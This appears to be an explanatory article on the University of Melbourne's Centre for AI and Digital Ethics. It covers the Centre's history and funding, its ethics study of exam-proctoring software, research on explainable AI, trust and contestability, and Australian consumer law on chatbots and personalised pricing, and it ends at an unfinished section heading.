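# The University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics: its research and policy work

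## How the Centre was founded, who runs it and how its disciplines work together

The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE, or the Centre) is a research, teaching and policy group at the University of Melbourne in Australia. Its lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers study the ethical and legal questions that arise when organisations use artificial intelligence and other digital technologies on people, for example to flag them as suspected cheats or give them financial advice. CAIDE's staff page, *People*, lists only a director, two deputy directors and one project coordinator. The three academics among them also hold posts in a faculty. The Centre has a much larger circle of doctoral students, theme leaders and collaborators whose main jobs are elsewhere. A paper by someone connected with the Centre is therefore not always the Centre's own work, and it often matters which post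 the author held when writing it.

### Launch, change of directors and relaunch

The University set up the Centre in March 2020, according to CAIDE's *Our Vision*. CAIDE lists Melbourne Law School and the Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology as its two founders, and each supplied a co-director. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, works on contracts, consumer rights and consumer credit, and on how new technologies affect them. Tim Miller, then a professor of computing at Melbourne, works on explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them.

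The first research fellows brought philosophy to the Centre. Simon Coghlan is a moral philosopher who also trained as a veterinarian. Marc Cheong has a doctorate in the analysis of Twitter data and writes on social media, ethics, existentialism and the theory of knowledge. A third fellow, Kobi Leins, came from international law and disarmament. All three belonged to the School of Computing and Information Systems, which placed philosophers and lawyers among engineers from the start.

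In CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the co-directors wrote that the pandemic had forced them to change their plans immediately, and that their main aim for the year was to build a network. Much of the Centre's early writing was about the pandemic, especially COVIDSafe, the federal government's contact-tracing app. In November 2020 the Centre opened an online summer academy for 33 doctoral students and early-career researchers. Sixteen came from the arts, seven each from law and computer science, and three from science.

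The next year, the Centre received its first large outside grant. The Menzies Foundation, an Australian charity, funded a four-year project on how lawyers should respond to new technologies, and Paterson, Miller and two other computing academics led it (CAIDE, 2021). The fellowships of Coghlan and Cheong, two of the Centre's central people, ran out at the end of 2021. Both stayed because the computing school gave them faculty-funded teaching posts in digital ethics, Coghlan as lecturer and Cheong as senior lecturer.

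Miller's term as co-director ended at some point between the end of 2021, when he signed the Centre's report in that role, and 6 September 2023, when the University of Queensland launched its AI Research Network. The notice for that event, *AI Research Network launch* (2023), listed him among the university's newly appointed AI experts. He is now a professor of artificial intelligence at Queensland and an honorary professor at Melbourne, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller*, and he gives his full title as TIET-UQ Chair of Data Science. The collaboration continued after his move, and in March 2024 the Centre released a report on lawyers and technology that he co-authored.

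Paterson became sole director. In 2024 Coghlan became deputy director and Cheong associate director, both new posts. Cheong later became co-deputy director. At the end of 2024, in a note in CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the three announced funding for a further five years, without naming the funder or the amount.

The formal relaunch followed on 22 April 2026, with a speech by Tony Haymet, Australia's Chief Scientist. Haymet (2026) noted that three holders of that office had now addressed the Centre: Alan Finkel at the launch, Cathy Foley by video in 2021, and himself. He praised the Centre for treating AI as a social system shaped by law, culture and markets, and described its place in national AI policy as an institution that helps others think, "not as a regulator". Praise is expected from a guest speaker, but his description of the role is accurate, because the Centre has no regulatory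 powers and works through research, teaching and advice. Paterson said in Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years* that the Centre had spent its first years explaining AI to the public and would now focus on narrower problems, such as deepfakes (faked images, video or audio of real people), and on particular uses of AI in justice, mental health and education.

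### Money, faculties and themes

The funding amounts the Centre has published are modest. The bank Unibank gave $50,000 for research on AI and gender bias by Cheong, Leah Ruppanner of the School of Social and Political Sciences, and doctoral student Sheilla Njoto. The University added $20,000 for teaching tools, including short programs that show students with no computing background how bias works in code. A law school grant of $8,372 paid for a study of workplace surveillance, and undergraduate interns produced the first blueprint for the proposal. In 2024 Cheong's team won 25,000 Canadian dollars from Canada's government for a project on anti-racism and technology ethics. The Centre has not published amounts for the bigger items, which are the Menzies grant, the five-year renewal, and money from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade for projects with Viet Nam and India.

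The Centre gives out some of its money as small seed grants to start projects. The first, in 2020, went to a team led by Fabio Mattioli of the Faculty of Arts to study how pilots feel about digital assistants in the cockpit. The Centre received ten proposals in 2021. The winners included a study of wearable devices that track children, led jointly from arts and engineering, and a study of automated nursing observations in acute psychiatric wards, led jointly from law and engineering.

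The Centre's doctoral places also combine disciplines. Six students currently hold places split between two faculties, and five of the six pair engineering with law, education, arts or music. This is probably the Centre's strongest way of mixing disciplines, since each student has to satisfy both faculties for several years, whereas a seminar panel lasts only an hour.

In 2020 the Centre's steering committee drew on law, engineering, arts and science. It has since been replaced by an advisory board of eight, which includes a philosopher, a music psychologist, a professor of health law and one member from outside the University, the company director Carmel Mulhern. Besides the two founding faculties, the member faculties are now arts, education, and medicine, dentistry and health sciences.

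Five themes now organise the research:

- AI, Society and the Digital Divide, under Cheong and his computing colleague Shanton Chang
- AI, Law and Legal Institutions, under Paterson, two other legal academics and a data specialist
- AI, Health and Wellbeing, whose leaders include two mental-health researchers
- The Ethics of Interacting with Machines, under Coghlan and Jacinthe Flore, who teaches history and philosophy of science
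- AI and the Future of Education, under two education academics

The current list of themes is recent. CAIDE's 2024 brochure, *Demystifying AI and Digital Ethics*, listed a different five. One of them, "AI and the philosophers", covered consciousness and whether machines can be moral. The closest successor to it is the theme on interacting with machines, and no current theme has philosophy in its title. CAIDE's *Research and Policy* shows that work on art, animals and Indigenous languages continues alongside the themes.

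### Students, publications and press

The Centre counts its own activity every year, and these are its figures.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students taught | 168 (main subject only) | 377 | 712 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| Media interviews | 10 radio and podcast appearances | no figure | 60 |
| Media articles by members | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Event registrations | over 1,500 | over 3,000 | 864 |

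Teaching has grown most solidly, mainly because of one subject. The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a master's subject in computer science that Coghlan led in 2024, grew from 169 students in 2021 to 400, so future software engineers are now the Centre's largest audience by far. The Centre's first subject, AI, Ethics and the Law, is open to undergraduates from other degrees and covers facial recognition, fake news and the use of algorithms to decide on jobs, credit and social services. It had 168 students in 2020 and 184 in 2024.

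The other rows need more careful reading. The 2024 research list includes papers by doctoral students and affiliated colleagues on subjects as far apart as cryptography and international students' use of Reddit, so the publication count reflects the wider network as much as the core staff. "Media interviews" was not a heading in 2020, and much of the jump to 60 came from journalists interviewing Shaanan Cohney, an affiliated computer scientist, about bitcoin and scam calls. Members wrote the same number of press articles in 2024 as in 2020. Event registrations fell even though the Centre held more events, most likely because the audience during lockdown had been at home and online.

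### Watching students sit exams

The most visible example of law, computing and philosophy working together is *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020), a paper on the ethics of software that supervises people taking exams at home. Many universities turned to this software when the pandemic shut their campuses, and the issue affected the University's own students. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson all gave the Centre as an affiliation, and *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper in 2021. They cited a 2020 poll in which 54% of educational institutions used such tools. Students at some universities had protested, and some of those universities had backed down.

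The paper first describes how the software works. A student installs a program or browser extension and lets it control the computer's camera and microphone. The student shows an identity card and may have to turn the camera in a full circle so a supervisor can check the room. During the exam, a machine-learning system trained on thousands of video examples looks for eye and head movements that seem to go with cheating, such as repeated glances away from the screen. When it detects one, it raises a "red flag", and a person decides, during the exam or afterwards, whether there was misconduct. The company typically keeps the recordings for weeks or months.

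Against this the authors set eight values. They took most of them from existing guidelines on AI ethics, where the same few principles keep recurring, and academic integrity from education:

- academic integrity: honest, rigorous exams and the institution's reputation for them
- fairness: equal access to equipment and a suitable room, and an unbiased judgement of who has cheated
- transparency: openness with students about which functions are switched on and how the flags work
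- non-maleficence, or not doing harm: software that is effective and safe for the person it watches
- privacy: protection of personal data, and of the body, behaviour and home that a camera exposes
- respect for autonomy: the student's say over recordings, the use of AI and strangers as supervisors
- liberty and trust: the wider effect on people's freedoms and on their trust in AI and universities
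- accountability: someone who answers for misuse, and a way for a student to contest a wrongful result

Critics of AI ethics complain that principles like these are vague, lack philosophical depth and fail to address injustice and imbalances of power. Coghlan and his co-authors grant that the principles are only a starting point. They respond by applying the principles to one concrete technology, which requires them to give each principle a definite meaning.

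The case for supervision rests on academic integrity. Cheating devalues a degree and is unfair to honest students, who must also choose between their principles and their class rank when they know that others cheat. A university that tolerates cheating also unintentionally teaches that honesty is unimportant. It is less clear whether students cheat more online, and the authors cite studies on both sides. They conclude that integrity gives universities a "non-trivial reason" to consider the software, which is a weaker claim than saying they should buy it.

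Remote exams are fairer to students who live far away, have limited mobility or look after children, but they disadvantage students who have no webcam or quiet room, or whose internet connection is poor, since a momentary dropout can void an exam. A university can lend equipment or let some students sit the exam on campus, though a later exam date may delay their graduation.

The authors conclude that the software is neither a "silver bullet" nor the "evil" that some opponents see in it, and that each institution must work through these considerations before it adopts a product and decides how to govern it. This is sensible but rather permissive, because the eight values are not ranked and two universities could apply them all in good faith and reach opposite decisions. In a later article on Pursuit, the University's online magazine, the Centre went a little further. It argued that supervision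 which protects privacy could be "life changing" for students whose disability keeps them off campus or who cannot afford to live near it, and asked readers to compare any monitoring technology with less intrusive alternatives.

*"It's been lovely watching you"* (2025), which Elisa Shioji wrote with Cohney and four others, examines how universities make decisions about exam-supervision software in practice. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a computer-security conference. Shioji's doctorate spans law and engineering. The Centre awarded her one of its first two doctoral scholarships in 2020, but she had to postpone her start until Australia's borders reopened. CAIDE also lists a prize-winning paper by Bingyi Han and two colleagues on how AI monitoring may affect students.

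### Biased images, animals and companion robots

Cheong's own research tends to use large datasets to study questions from ethics or social science. He and nine co-authors tested DALL-E Mini, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, for gender and racial bias, and a companion study covered its treatment of religion. Another project used machine reading to look for moral rules common to 256 societies.

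Coghlan draws on his veterinary background to study how AI affects other animals, in a field mostly concerned with human beings. In 2020 he and Lucy Sparrow wrote about the ethics of violence against animals in video games. Later papers covered digital technology and people's attitudes to apes in zoos, and the use of AI by vets. In 2024 he published *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* with the law professor Christine Parker, and co-wrote an article for *The Conversation*, a news site where academics write for the public, arguing that the law needs to protect animals from AI.

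His other long-running subject is machines that seem like people. In 2021 he and three colleagues studied what older adults consider when thinking about a robot companion, which included dignity, autonomy and the style of company. *Anthropomorphizing Machines: Reality or Popular Myth?*, a 2024 paper, examines the common belief that people credit machines with human thoughts and feelings. Whether they do matters for the care of lonely people. If someone chats to a robot as if it were fond of them but knows that it is not, they have not been deceived, so the objection that companion robots deceive people would not apply to them.

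## Research on explaining AI decisions, contesting them and trusting AI

Tim Miller, later the Centre's first computing co-director, argued that AI researchers should study how people explain things to each other, because people who treat machines a little like people may also expect them to explain things as a person would. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), written about three years before the Centre opened, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The papers he co-wrote as co-director, described below, give his affiliation as the University or its computing school, not the Centre.

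Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In a small sample of their papers, he and his colleagues had found that they typically did not build on social science at all. The engineers who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a lay person, and Miller called this "the inmates running the asylum". He drew four main findings from the older research:

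- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken.
- People select. An event may have countless causes, but an explainer cites one or two, and cognitive biases affect the choice.
- Causes satisfy people better than probabilities. A statistical pattern explains little to them unless they also learn what causes the pattern.
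- Explanation is social. The explainer adapts it to what the listener seems to believe already, as in a conversation.

These findings are about how people explain things to each other. Miller offered them as a starting point for designing explanations from AI systems, but researchers still had to test whether such explanations would help people use those systems.

### Why this outcome rather than that one

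In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) turned the first finding into a formal definition. Much explanation software lists the features that contributed to an output. If a program labels a picture as a crow, the list might include beak, feathers and wings. Magpies have all three, so the list doesn't help someone who asks why the program chose crow rather than magpie. A good answer mentions only what differs, such as the magpie's white colouring.

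The definition uses structural causal models, which Miller took from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. These models have exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. The exogenous values and the functions together determine the endogenous values. To find out what would have happened in other circumstances, one overrides a variable's value and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

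A refused loan shows how this works. The rule and all the figures here are invented. A bank's program looks at whether the form is complete (F), yearly income (I) and yearly debt repayments (D), and these depend on the applicant's circumstances, which are exogenous. Its output is:

- return the form, if F = no
- approve, if F = yes and I − D ≥ $50,000
- refuse, if F = yes and I − D < $50,000

An applicant submits a complete form showing an income of $60,000 and repayments of $18,000. That leaves $42,000, so the program refuses the application. An "actual cause" is a smallest set of facts that, if changed with other things held as they were, would have prevented the outcome. The income, the repayments and the completeness of the form are each an actual cause of the refusal. Higher income or lower repayments would have brought approval, and an incomplete form would have been returned without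 a refusal.

The applicant now asks why the bank refused rather than approved. Miller's answer is a pair of values for the same variable (or set of variables), one real and one imagined, and the pair must meet five conditions:

1. The real value is at least part of a cause of the real outcome. Repayments of $18,000 helped to cause the refusal.
2. The alternative outcome did not happen. The bank did not approve the loan.
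3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the imagined value is at least part of a cause of the alternative. With repayments of $10,000, exactly $50,000 is left and the program approves.
4. The two halves of the pair have nothing in common. This excludes the complete form, because approval requires one too.
5. The pair is as large as the other conditions permit.

If we look for the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal, the answer is that her repayments were $18,000 instead of $10,000, or that her income was $60,000 instead of $68,000. If she had asked why the bank refused her application instead of returning the form, the answer would have been that the form was complete.

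Whether a contrastive cause counts as an explanation depends on what the questioner knows. She must accept that the bank refused and did not approve. The cause's pair of values must account for that contrast in every situation she considers possible where the real value holds. The pair must also contain nothing unnecessary, and she must have been unsure of it beforehand. If she knows her income but not the repayments figure in the bank's file, only the repayments pair explains the refusal to her.

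Miller treats questions about two real cases separately, such as why a bank refused one applicant but approved her neighbour. If both have the same income, but the applicant's repayments are $18,000 and her neighbour's are $8,000, that difference answers the question without a hypothetical case.

Miller conceded that nobody can prove such a definition correct, but he argued that it is consistent and showed how it applies to classification and planning. The definition assumes that the explainer already has the causal model, which is easy to get for a three-line lending rule and much harder for a large neural network.

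### Explaining a game-playing program

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and two colleagues tested causal explanations on people. All four were at Melbourne, and the Centre did not yet exist. Their program had learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The researchers drew a graph by hand to show which variables influence which, and software estimated the strength of the links during training. If a viewer asked why the program had not built barracks, the answer was that a supply depot was more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. To keep answers short, the system gave only the first and last links of each causal chain.

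The team recruited 120 people in the United States through a crowd-work site and divided them evenly into four groups. One group saw game clips with no explanations. Another got explanations from an earlier method, which names a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. The third group got short causal explanations, and the fourth got detailed ones that included the smaller steps within each action. After watching five clips, participants saw eight more and predicted the program's next move each time. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

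The mean score out of 16 was 10.90 with short causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed ones, 8.97 with the earlier method and 8.53 with no explanation. The short version did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the earlier method (p = 0.034), while the detailed version did not. The short version's gain was moderate, given that answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The gain remained when the team rescored the answers without credit for "I don't know".

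Participants also found the short causal explanations more complete and satisfying than the earlier method's. They did not trust the program significantly more, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures that improved. It is also unclear how well the method works beyond StarCraft. The causal model predicted the program's next action about 95% of the time in that game but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose movements are continuous.

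### When trust is warranted

Madumal and colleagues suggested that trust may not have risen because their program was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If so, it was good that trust did not rise, since people should not trust a bad player. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues developed this idea into a theory. Miller was co-director of the centre by then, and his three co-authors worked at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI.

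The theory begins with vulnerability. A person can trust an AI system only if she knows that its output might lead to something she does not want. A loan officer who relies on a program's credit scores is vulnerable, because a wrong score can lead to a default. By this standard, the StarCraft questionnaire did not measure trust, because the viewers had nothing to lose if the program played badly.

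People also trust a system to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract. One person may trust a system to be accurate but not to protect privacy or treat people of different races equally, so researchers should state which contract they mean. Trust in a system's accuracy may also be justified only for some cases. A lending model might be right only half the time overall, yet usually right about one group of borrowers. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives the loan officer good reason to trust the model for that group, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

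A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and a user's trust in it is warranted if that trustworthiness is the cause. Suppose a user trusts a program because its interface looks expensive. Her trust would stay the same if the program's predictions got worse, so it is unwarranted even if those predictions are excellent. Distrust is likewise warranted if a system's untrustworthiness causes it, so an explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less.

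Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. A user gains intrinsic trust by understanding how the system actually reaches its outputs and finding that this matches her idea of sound reasoning. The paper compares this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. A lay person who doesn't know what sound reasoning would look like cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Users can learn about that behaviour from expert opinion, results in real use or test sets, and their trust is only as well founded as these evaluations.

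The theory also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This is more demanding than a questionnaire, and the authors called this area of research underdeveloped. A review of the field, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), cited them among the sources for the view that trust should rest on trustworthiness.

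### Challenging a decision

Loan applicants often have no say in whether a bank uses a program to assess them, so distrusting it does them little good. They may still be able to challenge the result, which is known as contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) asked what contestability should involve in *Conceptualising Contestability*. Henrietta Lyons was a student at Melbourne at the time, and Miller was still the centre's co-director.

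Their material came from the Australian government's consultation on eight voluntary principles for ethical AI, which it proposed in 2019. One principle called for an efficient process for people to challenge an algorithm's use or output. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier framework had treated contestability as a principle of its own. The consultation drew more than 130 written submissions, of which the government published 116. Lyons read them all, picked out the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, remedies or similar terms, and sorted the relevant passages into themes.

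The respondents disagreed about what contestability is. Some saw it as a basic democratic right, others as part of accountability or a way to achieve fairness. They agreed more on its purpose, which was to protect individuals against organisations that know far more about the system than they do. Many wanted the law to enforce it, and many wanted remedies such as compensation. Several warned against relying on it alone, because it puts the burden on the people harmed, who can rarely detect bias from their own case.

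Most respondents imagined people contesting AI decisions through the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman, regulator or court. National Australia Bank wanted the same accountability for human and AI decisions. Some respondents insisted on a human reviewer, while others pointed out that reviewers get tired, have biases and may decide similar cases differently.

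A person can contest a decision only if she knows about it, gets an explanation and has a clear route to a review. No submission described that route in detail, and few described what the explanation should contain. Miller's theory offers some guidance on the explanation. In the invented loan case, a contrastive explanation gives the applicant a specific figure to check, and if her repayments are really $9,000 she has a strong case. The explanation does not help her argue that the $50,000 threshold is unfair or that the program disadvantages people like her. Many submissions called for people to be able to contest such matters, including a system's design, its training data and its effects on groups.

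The study describes opinions, so it cannot show which procedure works. Most submissions came from universities and companies, and the authors acknowledged that few came from the people most likely to be harmed by automated decisions.

### Evidence instead of advice

By 2023 Miller had come to doubt the whole practice of recommending an answer and then explaining it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) extended this criticism to contrastive explanation, which he had worked on earlier, because in practice it served to persuade people to accept the machine's answer. He was still at Melbourne when he wrote the paper, though possibly no longer co-director.

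Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide and defends that advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision software behaves like Bluster, but when Miller put the choice to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The vote is weak evidence because the names favour Prudence.

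Miller's first objection is that some people rely on recommendations too much and accept wrong answers, while others rely on them too little and reject right ones. Both groups often fixate on one possibility and neglect the rest. Several experiments found that people barely looked at the explanations meant to help them. In a study of expert board gamers with an AI assistant, many players did not really engage with its recommendations, and explanations made no significant difference to their decisions.

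His other objection is that recommendations do not fit how people make decisions. A doctor who sees a puzzling symptom thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the most plausible. If a program recommends a diagnosis, she also has to work out why the program chose it. Under Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", she chooses which diagnoses to consider and the program supplies the evidence for and against each. He meant this for decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to think. Evaluative AI also takes more effort to use. In earlier experiments, methods that forced people to think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

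Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea. Miller had moved to Queensland by then, while Thao Le and Liz Sonenberg were at Melbourne's computing school. Their program measured how strongly a feature x of a house supports a hypothesis h about its price:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive result supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the program's answer and the evidence for and against it, another saw the same evidence with the answer hidden, and the evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels but no answer. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so a lower score is better.

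| | Answer and evidence | Evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The evaluative group had significantly better Brier scores than the other two groups and took no longer. However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them. Compared with people who were shown the program's answer, people using the evaluative display agreed with wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about 7 points more often. At those rates, the display leads to more correct choices only if the program is wrong more than about a quarter of the time, even if everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. In a smaller follow-up,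 misleading evidence led everyone in the evaluative group to choose the wrong price for one house.

An independent test of evaluative AI, Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Participants who could open the evidence for and against with two buttons had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for those with no help and 0.173 for those who saw only the program's estimate. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that evaluative AI did harm either. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened both sides of the evidence every time.

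The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the results. For example, Le's participants saw the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's had to click to see it. Both studies recruited lay people online, whereas Miller had mainly expert decisions in mind. For more specialised work, Le's team also built a tool that shows evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). Other researchers applied the approach to computer security alerts in *ContextBuddy* (2025).

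In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) still described the practical use of evaluative AI as at an early stage. They propose a network of arguments that support or attack one another, each with a weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm combines the weights and ranks the options. In their simplified medical example, anti-viral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument, which would build contestability into the tool. They have not tested it on users. One risk is that people may treat the top-ranked option as a recommendation, which evaluative AI was meant to avoid.

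### Over-reliance and unfaithful reasons

Recent work by others mostly supports Miller's diagnosis. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance on AI and sometimes increased it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were right.

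However, according to research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This suggests that Miller's title overstates the case, and that recommendations with explanations can work when the explanation is quick to verify.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that scores for trust and reliance in medicine miss both how AI falls short of helping patients and how clinicians use it well. They want studies done in realistic clinical settings, which the house-price and income experiments were not.

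Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent reason for an answer even if that reason played no part in producing it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. Under Jacovi and colleagues' theory, trust based on an explanation that misrepresents how the system reached its answer is unwarranted, because intrinsic trust requires the user to understand that process.

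Yin and colleagues argue that their networks avoid this, since the arguments a user sees are the same ones the algorithm uses to compute the ranking. The explanation is therefore faithful to the ranking, but some of the arguments may be invented if a language model supplied them. Yin and colleagues rely on users to challenge these errors, but over a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group did not open all the evidence.

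## Research on consumer protection when AI sells, advises or sets prices

Evaluative AI depends on users checking the evidence. Shoppers rarely have the time or knowledge to do that, so consumer law holds businesses responsible for what they tell and sell people, whatever technology they use. Consumer law is the main subject of Jeannie Paterson, the Centre's director. In their chapter *Consumer protection law and AI*, Paterson and Maker (2024) argue that the law is probably flexible enough to adapt to AI but needs recalibrating, because consumers face significant risks from AI and are often vulnerable. Yvette Maker was a senior research fellow at the Centre until 2021, when she left for the University of Tasmania. A draft of the chapter was public that year.

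The main statute, the Australian Consumer Law, covers the whole economy. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it with state and territory agencies. Paterson's work relies on four parts of it: the ban on misleading conduct, the ban on unconscionable conduct, the rules on unfair contract terms and the consumer guarantees.

### When a chatbot promises a refund

Suppose a customer is thinking of buying a $400 coat online. The shop gives refunds only for faulty goods, but its chatbot tells her she can return the coat within 30 days for any reason. She buys it and changes her mind a week later, but the shop refuses to take it back.

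Her best claim is for misleading or deceptive conduct. The Australian Treasury's discussion paper, *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), explains that the key question is whether the overall impression was misleading, whatever the shop intended. In its final report, published under the same title in 2025, the Treasury confirmed that a business can break this rule while acting honestly and reasonably. It saw no reason to relax the rule because chatbots "hallucinate", or make things up. The shop is therefore liable for what its chatbot said, even if another company built the software.

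To get compensation, the customer must prove what the chatbot told her, that it was misleading, and that she lost money because of it. She does not have to explain why the software went wrong. A screenshot would prove what the chatbot said, but it is harder to prove that the false promise caused her loss. If she would have bought the coat anyway, or only asked about refunds after paying, the promise did not cause the purchase. She may also recover less than $400, because she still has a coat of some value.

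Air Canada lost a similar case in Canada and had to give a grieving passenger a partial refund after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement travel policy.

Unconscionable conduct is harder to prove because the shop's behaviour must go against good conscience, not just be unfair. A single mistake by a chatbot would almost certainly not meet that standard. The customer's case would be stronger if managers knew that the chatbot kept inventing refunds and left it running because it increased sales.

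The shop might point to a line in its terms saying that customers cannot rely on the chatbot. A term in a standard-form contract, which the customer cannot negotiate, is void if it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, goes beyond what the business reasonably needs to protect its legitimate interests, and causes the customer detriment. The customer has to show the imbalance and the detriment, while the shop has to show that it needs the term.

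The consumer guarantees are minimum standards that a business cannot exclude. For example, a business must sell goods of acceptable quality and provide services with due care and skill. The guarantees do not help a customer who changes her mind about a coat that has no fault. If the coat has a major fault, she can choose a refund whatever the chatbot said, and she only has to show that the fault exists.

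The guarantees can also help the shop, because they cover most business purchases under $100,000. Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot. The business is liable to customers the chatbot misleads, but it can seek a remedy from the software company if the chatbot was not fit for purpose. This is convenient for customers, who deal only with the shop, but the shop may have to pay first and then pursue a much larger company. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, argued in its own *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* submission that AI developers should carry the risk instead of the businesses that use their products.

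Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case than a false promise. According to Treasury, a shop's chatbot that has no access to a rival's prices can recommend an appliance without mentioning that the rival sells it for less. The shop may break the law if it lets customers believe that the chatbot compares prices everywhere. A customer who loses money on an unsuitable recommendation may struggle to win damages without technical information about how the chatbot works.

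### Consent and the Google case

Much of Paterson's research concerns practices that can harm consumers even when nobody makes a false statement. In 2020, the year the Centre opened, she and Damian Clifford argued that consent is a weak safeguard for personal data. People click "agree" on long policies they have not read and cannot negotiate, and they cannot foresee how a company will later combine or use their data. The rules on unfair contract terms already address this problem in contracts by allowing a court to strike out a term that the customer formally accepted.

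In April 2021 the Federal Court held that Google had misled some Android users in 2017 and 2018 about its collection of their location data. Some users reasonably believed that a setting called "Location History" alone controlled whether Google kept data on where they went. Another setting, "Web & App Activity", also allowed Google to collect that data, and it was on by default. It was enough that some reasonable users would have been misled, even if others would have understood the settings.

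Paterson and the law professor Elise Bant responded within days with an article in *The Conversation* headed "why the Federal Court should throw the book at Google". They and Henry Cooney then analysed the case in a journal article on how to deter misleading privacy policies, which CAIDE lists among its 2021 publications. In August 2022 the court ordered Google to pay $60 million. This was a small deterrent, since Google's parent company, with revenue of about US$258 billion in 2021, would have taken in the amount of the fine in less than two hours.

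The case also shows the limits of the ban on misleading conduct. Google lost because its screens gave the wrong impression, but the ban is much harder to use against a company that accurately describes its data collection in a policy hardly anyone reads.

### Targeted adverts and personal prices

Paterson, Cheong and four colleagues wrote *The Hidden Harms of Targeted Advertising by Algorithm* (2021). The harms are hidden partly because people see only the adverts shown to them. An advert for an expensive loan may be accurate, but an algorithm may show it mainly to people who are short of money. They have no way of knowing that wealthier people see better offers.

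Existing law works well when an algorithm produces a false claim. In 2022 the ACCC won penalties against the hotel-comparison site Trivago because the site's algorithm gave consumers misleading results. Some respondents to the Treasury review pointed out that cases about omissions, or about subtle persuasion that affects people's judgement, are harder to prove. CHOICE's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a joint submission by six consumer groups, warned that companies can now use generative AI to write and illustrate adverts aimed at people with particular weaknesses, and can automate the whole process.

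Differential pricing (charging people different prices for the same thing) raises a similar problem. In *Transparency to Contest Differential Pricing* (2021), Paterson, Gabby Bush and Miller, all then at the Centre, argued that people need to know about it before they can contest it. For example, CHOICE found in 2020 that the dating app Tinder charged older Australians more. A 50-year-old who sees only her own price would not suspect age discrimination. Tinder later agreed with European authorities to stop pricing by age and to tell users about other kinds of personalisation.

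A notice that the price "has been personalised" would not help her much either. She needs to know what the price would have been if she were younger, which is a contrastive explanation as Miller defined it. Even with that explanation, she can complain effectively only if a law forbids the difference. Treasury noted that some remedies for AI-related discrimination are outside consumer law, in statutes such as the Age Discrimination Act.

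### Automated advice and telephone companies' chatbots

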